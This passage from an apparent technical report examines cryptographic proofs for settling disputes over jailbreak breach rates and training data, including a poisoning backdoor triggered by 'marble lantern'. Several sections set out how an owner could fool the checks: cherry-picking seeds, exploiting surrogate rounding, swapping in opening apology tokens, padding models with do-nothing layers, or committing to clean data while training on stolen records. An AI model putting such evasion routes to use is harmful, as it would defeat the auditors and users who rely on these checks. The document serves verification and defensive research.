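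They tested the system on image classifiers, simpler statistical models and a small language model called nanoGPT. For a classifier of handwritten digits, all the proofs for the test set together took up less than 100 megabytes. Language models were much harder because the system needed a separate proof for every token. The owner can generate the text first and then make these proofs in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total work.

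South and colleagues describe three ways to package the proofs. The owner can publish them all, combine them into one proof that still lists the answers, or write an extra circuit that checks the individual proofs and releases only the score. For the weapon-instructions template, this circuit would output "54 breaches in 200 runs". It would have to include an automated grader, as an enclave would.

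The finder and the owner must fix the 200 requests and their seeds before the owner runs anything. Otherwise, the owner could make proofs for 1,000 runs and publish the 200 most flattering, and every proof would be valid. The finder could cheat too, by trying seeds on the live service and submitting the ones that produced breaches, so neither side should pick the seeds alone. Each can instead contribute a random number. The owner publishes a salted hash of its number, then the finder announces theirs, and the seeds come from hashing the two numbers together.

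### How the cost has fallen

Song lists ZKML, a 2024 system that took 3,652 seconds, about an hour, to prove an answer from an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The next year, zkGPT proved an answer from GPT-2 in about 22 seconds. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) puts zkGPT's time at about 25 seconds. It also describes zkLLM, which proved an answer from a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof of only about 200 kilobytes.

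At 15 minutes a proof, the 299 runs it takes to rule out a success rate of 1% or more would need about 75 hours:

$$299 \times 15\ \text{minutes} = 4{,}485\ \text{minutes} \approx 75\ \text{hours}$$

That is slow but tolerable for a serious dispute, if each proof covers a whole answer.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team released FlashProve, built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on a 24-thread processor. An older system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un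 sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

At FlashProve's speed, proving 299 requests of that length would take about 46 minutes. The proofs would fill 5.6 gigabytes, and checking them one at a time would take about 85 minutes.

Sable, which also appeared in November, proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents, so 299 such proofs would cost about $19. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals some values calculated from the weights. Solberg warns that about 20,000 proofs would leak secret weights. A hundred disputes of 200 runs each would reach that number, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

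| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | About an hour | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | Under 15 minutes | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 22 to 25 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | No |

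The systems ran on different hardware and don't all prove the same thing, so the times give only a rough idea of progress.

Proving still takes far more computing than running the model. For the same text, FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a popular program for running language models, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. Song gives nearly the same range, 71 to 93. These figures compare proving with reading a prompt, which takes less computing per token than writing an answer, so the ratio for written answers is probably lower. Proving is practical for a disputed report, but hardly for every customer's conversation.

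FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which rules out attacks that rely on very long prompts. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture. Infobae reports that Anthropic warned that the time taken to make a proof might leak information about the weights.

FlashProve's biggest limitation here is that it doesn't check random sampling. If a model always picks the most likely token, it gives the same answer every time it receives the same request, so repeating a request 200 times can't measure a 30% success rate. Sending 200 different requests would measure a different rate from the one customers experience. Sable does cover sampling, using a seed that the server didn't choose.

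The FlashProve team also wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. These reduce the risk of a design error, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formal version and the running code all match. The program that generates the cryptographic proofs has no formal guarantee. A bug in it shouldn't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights, so the model's owner has the most reason to audit it.

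### The model in the proof may behave differently

These systems prove statements about an integer surrogate, a whole-number approximation of the model. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose results vary because of rounding. A circuit needs one correct result at every step, so its designers specify how to round each number.

On a set of Wikipedia articles, Sable's surrogate had the same most likely next token as the usual 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, Solberg reports mismatches at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If mismatches were independent, even the lower rate would give a 300-token answer less than a one-in-a-billion chance of matching throughout. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when FlashProve's developers scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software,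 none matched the surrogate's top choice at every token.

The surrogate can still be about as capable as the original model. On two newer models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge exam and a set of school maths problems. But similar scores don't mean a particular attack will give the same result on both.

Suppose that, under attack, a model scores "Sure" at 5.02 and "Sorry" at 5.00 as the first word of its reply. It always picks the higher-scoring word, so it complies and the attack works. If the surrogate's rounding lowers the score of "Sure" by 0.03, the surrogate refuses, and the owner can truthfully prove that the attack failed on the surrogate. A small change in the other direction could make an attack succeed only on the surrogate. Adversarial inputs are especially sensitive to rounding because an attacker who stops as soon as the model's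 answer flips leaves the input just over the boundary between refusing and complying.

Random sampling softens the effect. If the model picks between the two words at temperature 1, the probability of "Sure" is

$$\Pr[\text{Sure}] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}$$

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two scores. When "Sure" is 0.85 behind, it comes up 30% of the time. Lowering its score by another 0.03 reduces that to 29%, which hardly matters in a test of 200 runs. Differences could add up over a whole answer, though, and the comparisons on encyclopedia text and exam questions don't show by how much.

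The simplest solution is for the owner to offer the surrogate as its product, so that the proof applies to the model customers use. Solberg designed Sable with this in mind. If the owner won't do that, it should at least publish the conversion program before anyone reports a flaw. An owner that chooses the conversion afterwards might pick one on which the attack fails.

FlashProve also has a looser mode that accepts tokens other than the surrogate's top choice, within set limits. This could let a larger number of ordinary replies pass, but Ticong notes that a pass no longer shows how the text was generated. Like TOPLOC, this mode might therefore accept a refusal that the owner typed.

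### Proving the floating-point model itself

Song, an independent researcher, proposes a method that doesn't need the surrogate. In FlashProve-Next, released as a preprint in November 2026, the provider runs its normal software and records the numbers that pass between the model's operations. The provider then commits to this record and proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct to within rounding error.

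For each chosen piece, the circuit takes the inputs recorded from the real software, recalculates the result and works out how much rounding alone could have changed it. Because every piece starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next.

One of Song's reasons for avoiding a surrogate is that failed proofs can leak information. If an honest owner sometimes can't prove an answer because the real model and the surrogate disagreed, the failure depends on hidden numbers inside the model. Suppose this happens once in 2²⁰ requests, or about once in a million. Someone who sends 2²⁰ requests then has a

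$$1-(1-2^{-20})^{2^{20}} \approx 63\%$$

chance of seeing at least one failure. Somebody without the weights couldn't have predicted which request would fail, so the system isn't strictly zero-knowledge.

A few failed proofs wouldn't let anyone rebuild a large model, so the leak may matter little in practice. In a vulnerability dispute, the bigger worry is that if honest proofs sometimes fail, a model's owner can blame rounding whenever an answer would embarrass it. In Song's system, rounding should never make an honest proof fail, provided that the chips and software round within published limits. His tests supported that assumption in one configuration and contradicted it in another. Where the assumption is wrong, honest proofs fail, but the system still rejects dishonest ones.

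The system checks only a sample, so some cheating goes undetected. By default, it guarantees to catch an owner only if at least half of the computation, or half of the generated tokens, are wrong. It takes 105 random samples from each of three pools: the processing of the prompt, the processing of the answer and the choice of tokens. If half of a pool is wrong, the chance of missing every error is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even an owner that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have at most a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of escaping detection.

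These thresholds suit Song's main purpose, which is to catch providers that swap in a cheaper model and so get nearly everything wrong, but they don't suit a jailbreak dispute. If the model was about to comply, the owner could replace its first four tokens with the start of an apology, and the model would probably go on to refuse. In a 60-token refusal, only 6.7% of the tokens would break the sampling rule, far below the 50% limit. Lowering the limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and make proving about 6.6 times as much work, but this refusal would still pass. Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system doesn't protect against. For a vulnerability claim, the proof would have to cover the choice of every token.

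FlashProve-Next is also much less developed than its aims suggest. Proving one answer from a 600-million-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time with 153 samples. The whole process took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long as generating the answer. For a four-billion-parameter model, Song reports only development runs with a few samples. The argument for zero knowledge covers an earlier design, and Song leaves open whether the newer design, which produced these timings, is zero-knowledge.

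### A large model that does little work

Gong and colleagues show that an owner can produce valid proofs for a large model while doing only as much computation as a small one needs. Proof systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT keep the weights secret but make the architecture public, so customers may assume that a proof for an 80-layer model means that all 80 layers did useful computation.

Part of a typical layer takes its input *X*, computes an adjustment and adds it:

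$$X' = X + \varphi(\tilde{X}W_1)\,W_2$$

Here *X̃* is a rescaled copy of the input, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are weights, and *φ* is a simple function. If *W*₂ contains only zeros, the adjustment is zero and *X′* equals *X*. Zero weights can also make the attention part of the layer leave its input unchanged. A dishonest owner could take a 40-layer model, add 40 layers that do nothing, commit to all 80 and run only the original 40 for customers. Every equation in the 80-layer circuit would still hold. Gong and colleagues also describe a way to make a model look wider than it is. Neither method requires training or changes the quality of the answers.

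The proofs are meant to show that an answer is consistent with the committed weights, not how much computation produced it, so this isn't a flaw in them. The trick has little effect on most vulnerability claims. If customers get the 40 working layers, a jailbreak that works on the padded model also works on the product. The trick matters when the disputed promise is about the model's size, or when customers pay by size. Other evidence, such as unexpectedly fast answers, might still expose the owner.

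### The committed model and the deployed one

A valid proof, like an enclave's signature, doesn't show that customers get the committed model. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version is running as technically feasible and commercially useful, since an auditor could then tell whether test results still apply to the model in use.

To show that an attack works on the model customers use, the owner has to prove that the committed model produced answers those customers actually received. Customers also need to get the commitment from somebody who can vouch that it belongs to the named model. This works well against a dishonest reseller, because the owner can publish the commitment and customers can ask the reseller for proofs that match it.

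South and colleagues suggest that owners answer customers immediately and prove the answers later, a strategy they call "predict, then prove". Since proving every answer takes a lot of computation, customers can challenge particular answers, at random or because something looks wrong. The owner must then prove that the committed model gave that answer. If the model hashes don't match, the owner fails the challenge.

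Whoever found the weapon-instructions template could use this directly by submitting a prohibited answer from the live service and challenging the owner to prove where it came from. An owner that succeeds has itself confirmed the breach, while one that fails may have served a different model.

The finder could also have invented the answer, which would make an honest owner fail too. To prevent this, the owner has to sign every answer, as an enclave would, along with the prompt, the seed and the model's commitment. The live service would also have to run exactly the model in the circuit. In FlashProve's tests, none of 192 ordinary replies matched completely, so an honest owner that served the floating-point model would fail most strict challenges.

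### An owner who won't make the proof

The person who finds the attack can't make the proof because they don't have the model's weights. The owner can, but it has no commercial reason to prove that its own product gives out weapon instructions. Unless an agreement or the law requires it to respond, it can ignore the report.

A deadline can give the owner a reason to respond. The owner could promise in its disclosure policy that everyone may treat a finder's properly specified claim as confirmed if the owner doesn't publish valid proofs of all the agreed runs within, say, 14 days of receiving it. A buyer could put the same term in a contract, or a regulator could require it. A court does something similar when it rules against a defendant who never appears.

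With FlashProve, 200 requests of 1,024 tokens would take about half an hour to prove, so two weeks is generous for a model and prompt that the system can handle. With zkLLM, the same number of runs could take 50 hours. An owner whose model has no circuit yet would need much longer, and the policy should require the owner to build one before release.

The deadline would also need some protection against abuse, since a competitor could send thousands of challenges to waste the owner's computing power. South and colleagues allow for charging the challenger. The charge could be a deposit that covers the cost of the computing and is refunded if the attack works. This would discourage frivolous claims without putting off many serious ones, though someone with little money might still need an exemption.

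The owner must also keep the old model. Gong and colleagues note that an owner can prove an answer long after sending it by rerunning the same computation, but this requires the old weights, prompt and seed. An owner that deleted version 3.2 after releasing 3.3 could say no proof was possible. The policy should therefore specify how long the owner will keep withdrawn versions and count a missing file as a missed deadline.

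Even then, a missed deadline isn't evidence that the attack works. The proof software might have crashed, or the company might have closed. The deadline only determines who is at a disadvantage when the evidence is missing, which seems fair when one side holds all of it.

Owners have a much better reason to use proofs after a fix. If customers are worried about the template, the owner can commit to version 3.3, ask the finder for the variants they held back, and prove that all 299 runs ended in refusals. Customers can then check the result themselves. The owner must make the commitment before seeing the variants.

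### Proving that no attack works

Proving one breach takes one run. To prove that a fix is complete, the owner would have to show that no permitted input causes a breach:

$$\forall x \in S:\quad V\big(A(W,x,r)\big)=0 \ \text{ for every seed } r$$

where *S* is the set of all permitted inputs. The owner can't test them one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

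For some small models, mathematics can replace testing. Suppose a person detector computes the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ from two pixels. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A photograph that scores 0.5 above the threshold will therefore stay above it after any such change, including untested ones. The owner could keep the two weights secret and give a zero-knowledge proof that this calculation is correct.

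The method works badly on large models because the limits get looser at each step. For example, if a number *a* lies between −1 and 1, then *a* − *a* is always 0, but a program that treats the two copies separately will calculate a range of −2 to 2. Over many layers, the limits can become too wide to rule out a wrong answer, even when the model is safe. Song had the same problem with rounding errors. When he carried the limits through just part of one layer, they were tens of times larger than the actual errors, so his system starts again from recorded numbers at each operation.

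For a chat model, it is also hard to define exactly what to prove. "No pixel changes by more than 0.1" describes a precise set of inputs, but "any rewording of the template" and "instructions for building a weapon" have no precise boundaries. The owner could replace the rule with an automated grader, but the proof would then cover only what the grader detects. An owner that says it has proved a large chat model safe from jailbreaks has almost certainly proved something narrower, such as the number of failures on an agreed list of prompts.

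## Can a claim about training data be verified while the data stay hidden?

A proof about a model's answers doesn't show what data the model learned from. Suppose the owner of the chat model trained it partly on letters from a hospital, and three people make claims about the data:

- A patient says the model has memorised a passage from a letter about her.
- Another patient says the owner trained the model on his record, although the model has never printed any of it.
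- A customer says poisoned documents from a data supplier caused the "marble lantern" backdoor.

Outsiders usually can't settle claims about training data without seeing the data. Lawyers can sometimes search it under a court's supervision, but they then see other people's records. The owner can instead make a cryptographic commitment to the dataset and prove facts about it without revealing the data.

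### A hash tree over the dataset

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets an owner commit to a whole dataset with one short value and later prove that it contains a particular document. With four documents, it works like this:

1. The owner hashes each document *dᵢ* with its own salt *sᵢ*, which gives *hᵢ* = *H*(*sᵢ* ‖ *dᵢ*).
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives *h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) and *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄).
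3. It hashes those two together and publishes the result, called the root.

To prove that *d*₃ is in the dataset, the owner reveals *s*₃, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. A claimant who has a copy of *d*₃ can then calculate *h*₃, *h*₃₄ and the root, and compare the root with the published one. Doubling the number of documents adds only one hash to the proof. For a billion documents and hashes of 32 bytes, the proof needs

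$$\log_2 10^9 \approx 30\ \text{hashes}, \qquad 30 \times 32 = 960\ \text{bytes}$$

The salts protect the other documents. In the example, the claimant sees *h*₄, the hash of somebody else's document. If that document were a short record hashed without a salt, the claimant could guess its contents and check each guess against *h*₄. Every document needs its own salt because each proof reveals one.

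Proving that a document is absent takes more work. To do this without revealing every document, the owner can sort the tree by the documents' unsalted hashes. If a claimant's document has the hash 572, and 570 and 575 are next to each other in the tree, the document isn't there.

The owner must also prove that all the hashes in the tree are in order. Otherwise, it could put the document's hash in the wrong place and show the claimant a gap where the hash should be. If the owner reveals the neighbouring hashes, 570 and 575, the claimant can try to guess the documents behind them. A zero-knowledge proof solves both problems. The owner proves once that each hidden hash is larger than the one before, and then proves for each query that the claimant's hash falls between two hidden neighbours.

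*PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) tested proofs of presence and absence on 50,000 small photographs. With a standard hash function, checking 1,000 absent photographs took 53 milliseconds and about 7,200 hashes, while checking 1,000 present ones took 17 seconds and about 246,000 hashes. The proofs of presence were much longer than a compact tree would need, probably because the tree reserved a place for every possible hash. The method made no mistakes, whereas the best membership inference attack the paper cites was right at most 63.7% of the time. But the comparison favors the tree, because the tree relies on the owner committing to the right data and the attack doesn't.

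### Near-copies

Changing one comma in a document gives it a different hash. Owners routinely strip formatting and cut long texts into pieces before training, and websites copy each other with small changes. An owner could therefore truthfully prove that a patient's exact letter is absent from the dataset even though the dataset contains the same letter without its letterhead.

Part of the solution is to agree on a standard form for the text, such as lower case without punctuation, and build the tree from overlapping passages instead of whole documents. A 1,000-word letter contains 951 passages of 50 consecutive words. Using all of them makes the tree about a thousand times larger but adds only ten hashes to each proof. Changing one word in the middle of the letter alters 50 passages, and the other 901 still match. This method would still miss a paraphrase or a translation.

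*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a more flexible comparison. A program reduces each training image to a list of features, and the owner proves that none of these lists closely resembles the list for a claimant's image. The check cost $108 for 1,020 photographs of flowers, or about 10 cents each. At that price, comparing one document with a billion others would cost around $100 million. The owner and the claimant would also have to agree on how similar two items must be to count as a match.

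### Tying the dataset to the model

An owner could publish the root of a clean dataset and train its model on a different one. Every proof of presence or absence would then be valid but irrelevant to the model. To rule this out, the owner needs a proof of training, which shows that the committed weights came from training on the committed dataset.

Training repeats one calculation many times:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_t, B_t)$$

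Here *θₜ* is the set of weights after *t* steps, *Bₜ* is the batch of examples used in the next step, *ℓ* is the loss and *η* sets the step size. The proof has to show that each batch came from the committed dataset, that the owner computed the gradient correctly, and that each step began with the weights the previous one produced.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a system called ZkAudit that does this. Its training stage has four steps.

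1. The owner commits to each training example separately, sorts the commitments and publishes them.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the examples. This matters because an owner who controls the order can use it to plant hidden behaviour.
3. The owner trains the model, starting from random weights or from a public model, and makes a zero-knowledge proof for each batch.
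4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In the audit stage, someone proposes a function of the data and the weights, such as one that checks whether any training image resembles a given image. The owner calculates the answer and proves that the calculation used the same data and weights as in training. The owner can refuse a request that would reveal too much, such as a function that prints the dataset.

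ZkAudit keeps the weights and the data secret but makes the architecture public. Outsiders also learn the result of every audit. They can count the training examples too, because each example has its own commitment.

Like the proofs in the last section, ZkAudit uses whole-number arithmetic. This is a particular problem for training because each step changes the weights so little. If a program stores weights in thousandths and always rounds down, an update of 0.0006 becomes zero and has no effect. Rounding to the nearest thousandth keeps the update as 0.001. In tests on a standard image collection, rounding to the nearest value instead of down improved accuracy by up to 11.3 percentage points.

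Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on a small film recommender and on MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier. They adapted an existing MobileNet v2 model to photographs of skin diseases, flowers and cars, and its accuracy was within 0.7 points of what ordinary training achieved. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. They ran the full training but only estimated the cost of proving it, which was $282 for the cheapest run that came within one point of ordinary accuracy.

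These costs are manageable for small models, but they grow with the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier proofs of training, including Kaizen, which needs 882 seconds per step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take about 2.8 years, and many language models have more than a hundred times as many parameters. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect that merging the proofs of repeated steps could cut ZkAudit's costs at least tenfold, but they had not tried it.

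An enclave could link a large model to its dataset with less computation by training the model on the committed data and signing a statement that names the dataset and the final weights. Asad and Grunseid's tests suggest that this would slow training only modestly, but anyone relying on the statement would have to trust the hardware and whoever controls it.

### An owner who picks the random seed

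An owner can give a valid proof of training and still have some influence over the result. Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, so an owner could train many models from different seeds and publish the proof for the one it prefers.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, trained 1,000 models on the same data with different seeds. By choosing among them, an owner could reverse up to 13.4% of the predictions that a reference model had made with some confidence. When ZkAudit has no public source of random numbers, it derives the seed from a hash of the dataset's commitment. This doesn't completely prevent the manipulation, because the owner can change the salts to get a new seed. The seed should therefore come from a source that the owner can't influence and that produces random numbers only after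 the owner has committed to the data.

Tan and colleagues suggest ignoring how the owner trained the model and proving that the result is close to the best possible one. This works when the loss has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point *w*\*. The slope is zero at the bottom, so a small slope means that the model is close to it:

$$\lVert w - w^{*}\rVert \le \frac{\lVert \nabla L(w)\rVert}{\lambda}$$

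Here *w* is the trained model, *L* is its loss on the dataset, and *λ* is the strength of a penalty on large weights, which keeps the bowl-shaped loss from being too flat. The owner can prove this bound without knowing *w*\*, and the size of the proof's calculation doesn't depend on the number of training steps. In tests on two simple kinds of classifier, some circuits were up to 246 times smaller than those for proving the whole training process. But the loss of an ordinary language model doesn't have this bowl shape, so the bound can't replace a proof of training for the chat model.

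### Was this passage memorised?

The owner can prove that the model leaked the patient's letter by combining two proofs. A proof about the model, like those in the last section, shows that the committed weights produced the passage, and a hash-tree proof shows that the letter was in the dataset. If the dataset also contains a long, distinctive passage that the patient can identify, the owner can prove this without revealing the rest of the letter.

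Liang and colleagues offer a way to test for memorisation without the training data. Their system, zkLLMPoT, proves how well a finished, committed model predicts a text that an auditor chooses. It doesn't prove training, although the "PoT" in its name stands for "proof of training".

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, and the owner builds the circuit for it.
2. The owner commits to the model's weights.
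3. Only then does the auditor choose the text, so the owner can't adjust the model to suit it.
4. The owner calculates the score and proves that it is correct.

For memorisation, the score is the model's loss on the passage:

$$L = -\sum_{i}\ln p(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Perfect prediction gives a loss of zero. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.98, the total loss is about 1. At a probability of 0.1 each, it is about 115.

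A low loss doesn't always mean that a model memorised a passage, because some text is easy to predict. The auditor should therefore compare the model's loss on the real passage with its loss on altered versions. Suppose the patient's letter contains her phone number. If the model predicts her number far better than 999 random ones in the same place, it has almost certainly memorised the number. But the model might have learned the number from a phone directory, so the test doesn't prove that the owner used the letter.

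The test works especially well for the canaries that publishers hide in web pages, because a canary appears nowhere else. A low loss on it therefore shows that the model was trained on the page or a copy of it. Many commercial services withhold the probabilities that a publisher needs to rank a canary against other strings, but the model's owner could use zkLLMPoT to prove the model's loss on the canary and on 999 other strings without revealing the weights.

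Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. At 131 seconds each, testing 1,000 strings of that length would take about 36 hours, though most canaries are much shorter. The researchers calculated these times by adding up separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete audit of a real model might take longer. The proof also covers a whole-number copy of the model. Using this copy should rarely change whether a strongly memorised passage stands out, but it could matter in a close case.

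### Was this record used?

The patient whose record never appeared in an answer needs a proof about the training data. If the owner has a hash tree and a proof of training, it can show him whether his record was among the documents used in training. Without the proof of training, he should believe an admission more readily than a denial, because the owner has little reason to claim falsely that it used his medical record and a strong reason to deny it falsely.

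Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to link a model to a dataset without the expense of proving every training step. In their system, a hospital builds a hash tree over its data and signs the root. The model's owner adapts an existing model to the data and commits to the change in the weights, Δ*W* = *W* − *W*₀. It then calculates a fingerprint for each layer *j*:

$$B_j = \langle \Delta W_j, v_j\rangle$$

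The list *vⱼ* contains random-looking numbers derived from the secret values the owner used to commit to the hospital's signature. The owner proves that the signature is genuine and that the subtraction and the fingerprint calculation are correct.

ZKPROV does not prove that a model was trained on the authorised data, although Namazi and colleagues claim that the model could not have reached its final state without it. An owner could get the hospital's signature, train on stolen records instead, and put the resulting weight change Δ*W* into the same equations. The equations would still hold because none of them describes how training changed the weights. Namazi and colleagues suggest adding a proof-of-training system such as Kaizen, but that would bring back the heavy computation they wanted to avoid. They also give inconsistent timings for generating a proof, about 0.8 to 1.5 seconds in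 one part of the paper and 122 seconds in another. ZKPROV does prove that the owner holds the hospital's signature, which would be useful for checking who supplied the data.

#### Comparing two secret datasets

A hospital that suspects an owner of using thousands of stolen records may not want to show them to the owner. It also can't safely send unsalted hashes, since the owner could guess the shorter records. The two sides can compare records privately by using secret numbers, *a* for the hospital and *b* for the owner. They convert each record into a number *x* and do the following calculations with remainders after division by a large prime:

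$$(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a$$

The hospital sends *xᵃ* for each of its records, and the owner raises them to the power *b*. The owner sends *xᵇ* for each of its own records, and the hospital raises them to the power *a*. A record that both sides hold gives the same final number from both sides, and the other records stay hidden.

A dishonest hospital could add guesses about other people to its list, so it should commit to the list beforehand. Because the owner could cheat by leaving out the disputed records, the comparison has to use the same data as a proof of training.

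*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) combines the two with a different cryptographic method. In the thesis's example, a bank suspects a financial company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank commits to its records before training starts, and the company later proves how it trained the model and which training records match the bank's. An auditor can check both proofs without seeing the data. In tests that mixed the bank's records with others in different proportions, the system identified every bank record and made no false matches.

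Sharma's system handles only linear and logistic regression, two of the simplest kinds of model, and makes the final weights public. For batches of up to 256 records with 23 features each, proving a training step took up to about 3 seconds and checking the proof took about half a second. Checking whether a record belonged to the bank added 4.5 milliseconds. Because the system looks for identical records, a company could probably avoid detection by slightly changing each one.

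Sharma also identifies a more serious gap and calls closing it the highest priority for future work. The company makes one commitment for the training proof and another for the comparison, and the system doesn't prove that both cover the same data. A company could therefore train on stolen records and submit clean ones for comparison.

#### Proving a fact about the whole dataset

An owner might make a claim about the makeup of a dataset rather than a single record, such as that half the patients in it were women or that every document came from a licensed supplier. Proving such a claim without revealing the records is called property attestation. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways to do this, assuming the verifier is allowed to read the model's weights.

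The method that needs less computation infers the property from the model's weights. The verifier trains about a thousand models on datasets with different proportions of women, then trains a classifier to recognise the proportion from a model's first layer. When Duddu and colleagues set the classifier to accept 5% of false claims, it recognised every model trained on census data with no women or only women, but only 13% of those trained on data that was about half women. A dishonest owner could also get a false claim accepted by slightly altering the first layer. Training the classifier on altered models helped, but in some tests it still accepted about a third of them.

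The more reliable way is to split the data into random-looking shares and give them to two companies that promise not to combine them. The companies' computers jointly check the property and train the model, so the owner can't switch datasets between the two tasks. Checking the property takes little computation, but training small models took 18 to 35 minutes and transferred 229 to 1,438 gigabytes between the computers. Duddu and colleagues therefore suggest using inference first and keeping the joint calculation for appeals or spot checks.

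#### Data outside the commitment

Even a complete proof of training covers only the training it describes. ZkAudit can start from a public model, and a record used to train that model would not appear in the new dataset. The owner could then truthfully prove that the record is absent from that dataset, even if the finished model has memorised it. The same problem arises if an owner trains one model on the record and then trains another on the first model's answers. An owner who denies using a record should therefore state which stages of training the denial covers, and verifiers should ask about any earlier model whose weights or answers the owner used.

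For most models already in use, claims about training data are harder to verify if nobody committed to the data before training. An owner can still build a hash tree today, but could leave out embarrassing records first. Nor can the owner retroactively make a ZkAudit proof for an ordinary floating-point model, because repeating the training in whole numbers would give different weights. The loss test still works, since it needs only the finished model. It may show that an old model memorised a record, but it can't show that the owner never used that record.

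### Did the poisoned documents cause the fault?

If the owner had committed to the dataset, it could prove how many training documents contain the phrase "marble lantern". If the supplier had also signed its delivery, the owner could prove that those documents came from that supplier. But finding the phrase doesn't prove that those documents caused the backdoor.

A proof of training doesn't show that the data are free of poison either. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that ZkAudit doesn't protect against poisoning. If the committed dataset contains poison, honest training will produce a poisoned model and a valid proof. Sun and Zhang say that an owner could prove its dataset free of poisoning by running statistical tests on it. Such a proof would show only that the data passed the tests, and Sun and Zhang's experiments didn't cover poisoning.

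Proving the cause still takes a model retrained without the suspicious documents. If *D* is the full dataset and *P* is the set of suspicious documents, their effect is

$$\Delta = \Pr[\text{breach}\mid D] - \Pr[\text{breach}\mid D\setminus P]$$

with the trigger in every prompt. If the breach rate falls from the reported 90% to 1% when the owner removes *P*, the documents are very likely the cause. Everything else in the two runs should be as similar as possible, including the initial weights and the number of steps. It would also help to replace the removed documents with clean ones of the same kind, so that both models train on the same amount of text.

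The claim should cover the whole group of suspicious documents. If an attacker planted 250 documents when 100 would have been enough, the attack would still work after removing any single one, so the owner could say that each one was harmless.

One pair of runs might differ by chance, so suppose the owner trains four models with the documents and four without, using seeds it didn't choose. If the documents had no effect, the chance that the four models trained on them would have the four highest breach rates is

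$$\frac{1}{\binom{8}{4}} = \frac{1}{70} \approx 1.4\%$$

ZkAudit can prove each training run and show that the datasets differ only in the disputed documents. A similar audit trains a model twice and compares the results. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put its cost at $8,456 for their film recommender. At that rate, eight runs would cost about $34,000. Retraining a large language model eight times would usually be too expensive even without the proofs.

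A test that needs less computation can narrow down the cause if the owner committed to copies of the model at different points in training. If the backdoor is absent from the copy made just before the supplier's documents enter training and present in the copy made just after, the cause probably lies in that stage, though other documents from the same stage might be responsible. Repeating only that stage without the supplier's documents would give stronger evidence.

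Even a perfect comparison can't show who put the documents in the training data or whether they meant to cause harm. The phrase might have come from a novel in which a villain says it before doing something terrible. A court would need other evidence to hold the supplier responsible.

The table shows what each method could settle if the owner cooperates.

| Method | Passage memorised | Record used | Poison caused the fault |
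|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree alone | Shows that the passage is in a dataset the owner chose | An admission is credible; a denial isn't | Finds suspicious documents, but not their effect |
| Hash tree with proof of training, as in ZkAudit | Yes, with a proof that the model produced the passage | Yes, for the stages it covers and the agreed form of matching | Yes, with proved runs that leave the documents out |
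| Proof of a model's loss, as in zkLLMPoT | Yes, if altered versions score much worse | Only for something unique, such as a canary | Can narrow the cause to one stage of training |
| Signed dataset, as in ZKPROV | No | Shows who approved a dataset, not that the owner trained on it | Can help trace documents to a supplier |
| Property attestation | No | Gives proportions or counts, not individual records | Can count suspicious documents |
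| Sharma's private comparison | No | Yes, for identical records and simple models, once the two commitments are linked | No |

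## What if the attack or the result must stay secret too?

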